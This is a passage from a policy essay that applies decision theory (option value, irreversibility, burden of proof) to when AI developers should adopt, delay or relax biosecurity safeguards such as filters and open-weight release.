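C(Thursday) < k × C(Friday) + (1 − k) × b × L,

where k is the chance that Friday's forecast will make them cancel, b is the chance of bad weather if they go ahead, and L is the loss from bad weather on the day.

Suppose that cancelling costs $10,000 on Thursday and $30,000 on Friday, that bad weather would cost $100,000, and that Thursday's forecast gives a 20% chance of it. If Friday's forecast will be only somewhat better, the chance of cancelling on Friday (k) might be 30%, and the chance of bad weather if the event goes ahead (b) might be 5%. Waiting then costs an average of $9,000 + $3,500 = $12,500, so the organiser should cancel now. If Friday's forecast will be perfect, k is 20% and b is zero, so waiting costs an average of only $6,000 and the organiser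 should wait. The right decision therefore depends on how much better the next forecast will be, even when the chance of bad weather is the same.

Jewson and colleagues compared their method with three simpler strategies. Their method always did at least as well as the others on artificial forecast data. It also did better overall on real forecasts, although the best of the simpler strategies sometimes beat it.

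Forecasters can estimate k and b from past forecasts, whereas an AI developer has to guess how informative the next test will be. Waiting is also riskier for the developer, because somebody can misuse the model in the meantime, while bad weather can't affect the organiser's event before Saturday. But the developer can add a filter now and remove it when better evidence arrives, whereas cancelling the event is final.

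A developer can therefore adopt a removable safeguard while it waits for the trial, and should do so if the expected harm prevented during the wait exceeds the safeguard's cost. Over six months, the safeguard would prevent an expected $20 million of harm. The developer should adopt it immediately if it costs $5 million a year, or $2.5 million over the wait, but should wait for the trial if it costs $50 million a year, or $25 million over the wait.

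### When one choice can't be undone

Some choices can't be reversed when the evidence arrives. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry, in the same year, showed that when one choice is irreversible, keeping the other open has a value of its own. A standard example is a government deciding whether to clear a forest for farming. If it waits, it can still clear the forest later, but once it has done so, it can't restore the original.

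Suppose that farming would be worth $10 million in the first decade and $50 million afterwards, or $60 million in total. The forest is worth $5 million in the first decade. After that, there is a 40% chance that it proves to be worth $100 million, perhaps because of a rare species, and a 60% chance that it is worth only $10 million. Preserving it permanently is worth

5 + 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 10 = $51 million,

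so an ordinary comparison favours clearing it now. But a government that waits a decade can preserve the forest if it turns out to be valuable and clear it otherwise. Waiting is worth

5 + 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = $75 million,

which is $15 million better than clearing now. Economists call this gain quasi-option value. It doesn't depend on any dislike of risk, since the calculation uses only averages.

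OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that nobody gains from delay if they can't learn anything from it. If the government had learned nothing more after a decade, its best choice then would be to clear the forest, and it would have lost $5 million by waiting.

The gain from keeping options open can also be small compared with other uncertainties. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which quasi-option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than uncertainty about the forest's value. Precautions can be irreversible too, since money spent on controlling pollution may be unrecoverable. The argument therefore supports whichever choice is easier to undo, which isn't always the cautious one.

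### Does expecting to learn justify more caution?

People use the prospect of better information to argue both for delaying precautions and for taking them now. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, worked out when each argument is right. They imagined people consuming something that may turn out to be toxic, with early consumption adding to later damage, and compared two societies that face the same risk, only one of which expects better information.

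Expecting to learn more affects how much a society should consume now in two opposing ways. A society that can adjust to later evidence can expect to do better in the future, so it has less reason to hold back now. But how much it can safely consume later also depends on what it learns, and prudent people prepare for that uncertainty by consuming less today.

Which effect is larger depends on people's attitudes to risk. Gollier and colleagues found that better information leads to more caution now only if

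prudence > 2 × risk aversion,

where prudence measures how strongly uncertainty about the future makes people save. In a common economic model with a single number for risk aversion, that number has to be below 1. Published estimates range from 0.1 to 100, so economics doesn't settle the matter.

Irreversibility pushes towards caution. In one simulation with risk aversion of 0.5, the prospect of better information cut early consumption from 10 units to 4. When people also couldn't remove the toxic substance later, consumption fell below 2. With risk aversion of 2, the two together could either raise or lower early consumption.

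When an AI model is hosted, meaning it runs on the developer's computers, harm accumulates slowly if the developer can tighten the safeguards in time. In that case, a developer who expects better evidence soon has a fairly good reason to postpone expensive measures. That expectation is a poor reason to publish the model, because nobody can take it back afterward.

### Hosted models and published weights

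The next example, again with invented figures, shows how much it matters that nobody can take back a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) once they are published.

Suppose publishing the weights would bring $60 million a year more in benefits than hosting the model. There is a 10% chance that the model gives novices a large uplift, in which case the published weights would add $400 million of expected harm a year. The model will matter for three years. The developer can publish now, or it can wait six months for the trial described above and meanwhile host the model with safeguards that prevent this harm.

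| | Weights can't be recalled | If they could be recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | $60 million | **$121 million** |
| Wait, and publish only after a negative result | **$111 million** | $111 million |

Publishing now brings an average net benefit of $20 million a year. If the developer could withdraw the weights after a bad result, it should publish immediately, since it would gain six months of benefits and could still reverse the decision. Because it can't withdraw them, waiting is better by $51 million, far more than the trial would cost. A hosted release is closer to the reversible case in the right-hand column.

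*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. The framework, from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, recommends lower capability thresholds for models with published weights, and testing those models after modifications that an attacker might make. A skilled team can remove a model's safeguards once and share the result with users who don't know how to do it themselves.

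The models in question are also more capable than they used to be. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that the gap between published models and the best hosted ones has narrowed considerably.

Waiting also delays the benefits of published weights for security teams that need to run a model on their own machines, hospitals that can't send data elsewhere, and speakers of languages that large companies neglect. Tse and colleagues recommend staged release as a compromise. Vetted security partners tested the model GLM-5.3 first, other users then got hosted access, and the developer published the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. Each stage gave the developer evidence while it could still change its plans.

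Removing hazardous material from the training data is one of the most durable safeguards for models with published weights, because it makes dangerous knowledge much harder to restore later. Developers have to do this before training, so they can't wait to test the finished model before deciding.

### Trials that take longer than a release

Four new frontier models came out during the Active Site trial, which Luca Righetti helped run and whose lessons he described for METR. Companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so no developer could run such a trial before each release.

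Money was a smaller obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, between Righetti's figures for two of the main biology benchmarks, $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. He thinks the shortage is of people who can run a large study well, since the trial needed four people's full attention for more than a year.

He proposes running trials separately from releases, perhaps every six months. Developers would still run benchmarks on each new model, and the trials would show which benchmark results predict how much a model helps people in practice. For example, if people using models above a certain virology score did much better in the laboratory, a developer could treat that score as a warning for its next model.

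Righetti notes that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so letting participants use another model adds little to the total. But comparing models would require a separate group for each model and many more participants, so two trials a year would validate benchmarks only slowly. He also limits the proposal to releases that are at least partly reversible, where a few months of extra risk would be tolerable.

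If a trial finds large uplift, that result still applies to later models, but a finding of little or no uplift soon goes out of date. Trials are therefore better suited to justifying a new safeguard, such as the $50 million one, than to justifying the removal of an old one.

Better tests may also be slow to arrive for the dangers that now worry developers most. Testing whether AI helps experts design new weapons would require teams of experts instead of novices, and a way to measure success at something nobody has done. Painter (2025) warned in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that it was becoming harder to find tasks that models fail, and therefore harder to argue that they lack an ability. If no planned test could give a clear answer, a developer shouldn't delay a decision to wait for one.

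For these reasons, Righetti thinks companies should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. Teams of engineers probably spent months developing filters for biological and chemical weapons.

Suppose the $50 million safeguard took six months to build. A developer that started only after a positive result would lose half a year's net benefit, or $103 million. The chance of a positive result is 12.5%, so it is worth spending up to about $13 million extra to have the safeguard ready beforehand, even though the developer will probably never use it.

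### Writing a precaution that can end

A developer that acts on weak evidence should say in advance what would change its mind. Under the European Commission's guidance, precautions are provisional, and aid agencies attach an action to each forecast trigger. A written plan for a provisional AI safeguard needs to include at least the result that would strengthen it, the result that would relax it, a review date and a named decision-maker. The draft below is for a hosted model with a biology filter that costs $5 million a year, and its numbers are only suggestions.

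| Part of the rule | Draft text |
|---|---|
| Safeguard | From the day of release, a filter blocks help with obtaining, growing or modifying listed pathogens. |
| Strengthen | If novices with this model, or a less capable one, complete the core laboratory tasks at least 15 percentage points more often than novices without AI, extend the filter to related virology within 14 days, with exceptions for vetted researchers. |
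| Relax | If a trial of this model, or a more capable one, puts the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for uplift below 10 percentage points, replace the filter with logging. |
| Narrow | If the filter wrongly refuses more than 1% of harmless biology requests, narrow it, provided that it still stops at least 95% of the test attacks it stopped before. |
| Review | On 1 June 2027, every six months after that, and within 30 days of any relevant trial result. |
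| Decision-maker | The head of safeguards, by name, who publishes the decision and the reasons. |
| If nobody decides | The filter stays. |

The rule allows the decision-maker to strengthen the filter based on a weaker model's result, but to relax it only based on a result from an equally or more capable model. Righetti gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find.

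The Active Site trial would have met the condition for relaxing the filter on the models it tested. Its estimate of uplift was slightly negative, and the upper end of the interval was about 6 or 7 percentage points. In the illustration, that evidence would have reduced the probability of a fivefold uplift from 10% to 0.3%, below the filter's action threshold of 1.25%. The same result wouldn't justify relaxing the filter on a more capable model released in 2026.

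The condition must also be achievable. If a model gave novices no help and about 6.6% of them succeeded anyway, a trial with roughly 100 people in each group would meet the 10-point condition about 80% of the time. If a filter imposes so little burden that no realistic trial could bring the probability below its threshold, the developer should leave out the "relax" clause and keep the one about wrong refusals.

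Developers can set specific goals with dates. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal from February 2026 to build an internal method of finding weaknesses in its chemical and biological weapons filters. By 1 January 2027, the method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders in Anthropic's paid bug-hunting programme combined. Anthropic compared the results and announced that it had met the goal on 6 October. However, the company set the goal and judged the result itself.

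### Who should have to prove that a safeguard can go?

The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is missing or unclear, so it should depend on how large the safeguard's downsides are. A filter with few downsides has a low action threshold, and anyone who wants to remove it should have to show that the danger is very unlikely. A measure with a threshold of 25% needs much stronger support to continue. It should lapse on its review date unless the decision-maker renews it and explains why. Otherwise an ambiguous test result could keep a burdensome measure in place indefinitely.

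For safeguards with few drawbacks, the developer should bear the burden of proof, because it controls the model and holds most of the test results. Anthropic's May 2025 policy worked roughly this way, leading the company to protect Claude Opus 4 before it was sure the safeguards were needed. The developer should also publish how often the model wrongly refuses requests, since biologists can't show how much useful work a filter prevents without that information. The developer has to meet the whole burden of proof before it publishes a model's weights, because it can't correct that decision at a later review.

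One objection is that a company that runs the tests and interprets the results will find reasons to relax its precautions, because it pays for the safeguard while other people would suffer most of the harm. It can also rewrite its own rules. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite says that the company could always revise its policy, although many people saw the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast".

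A safeguard can also fail without anybody deciding to relax it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports an 11-month gap in these filters, which Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report. The company also downgraded a verdict from February. The disclosure counts in favour of regular reports, but the length of the gap shows that somebody should check that safeguards are running. GovAI says the reports still rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose.

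Giving the whole decision to outsiders also has problems, because reviewers, like officials, risk more blame for removing a safeguard than for keeping it. Gollier and Treich note in *Precautionary principle* that interested parties can exploit missing evidence, and that people can also misuse precaution, for example to protect an industry from competition.

A narrower role for outsiders would avoid much of this. The developer would write the conditions before the trial starts, and an independent reviewer would check the data and decide whether the result meets them. Painter wants outside researchers to examine whether the tests are good proxies for the dangerous ability, because publishing evaluations achieves little if nobody competent reads them. The developer could strengthen a safeguard at any time but would need the reviewer's confirmation to relax one. To change the conditions after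 seeing the result, it would have to publish both versions and wait for the next review.
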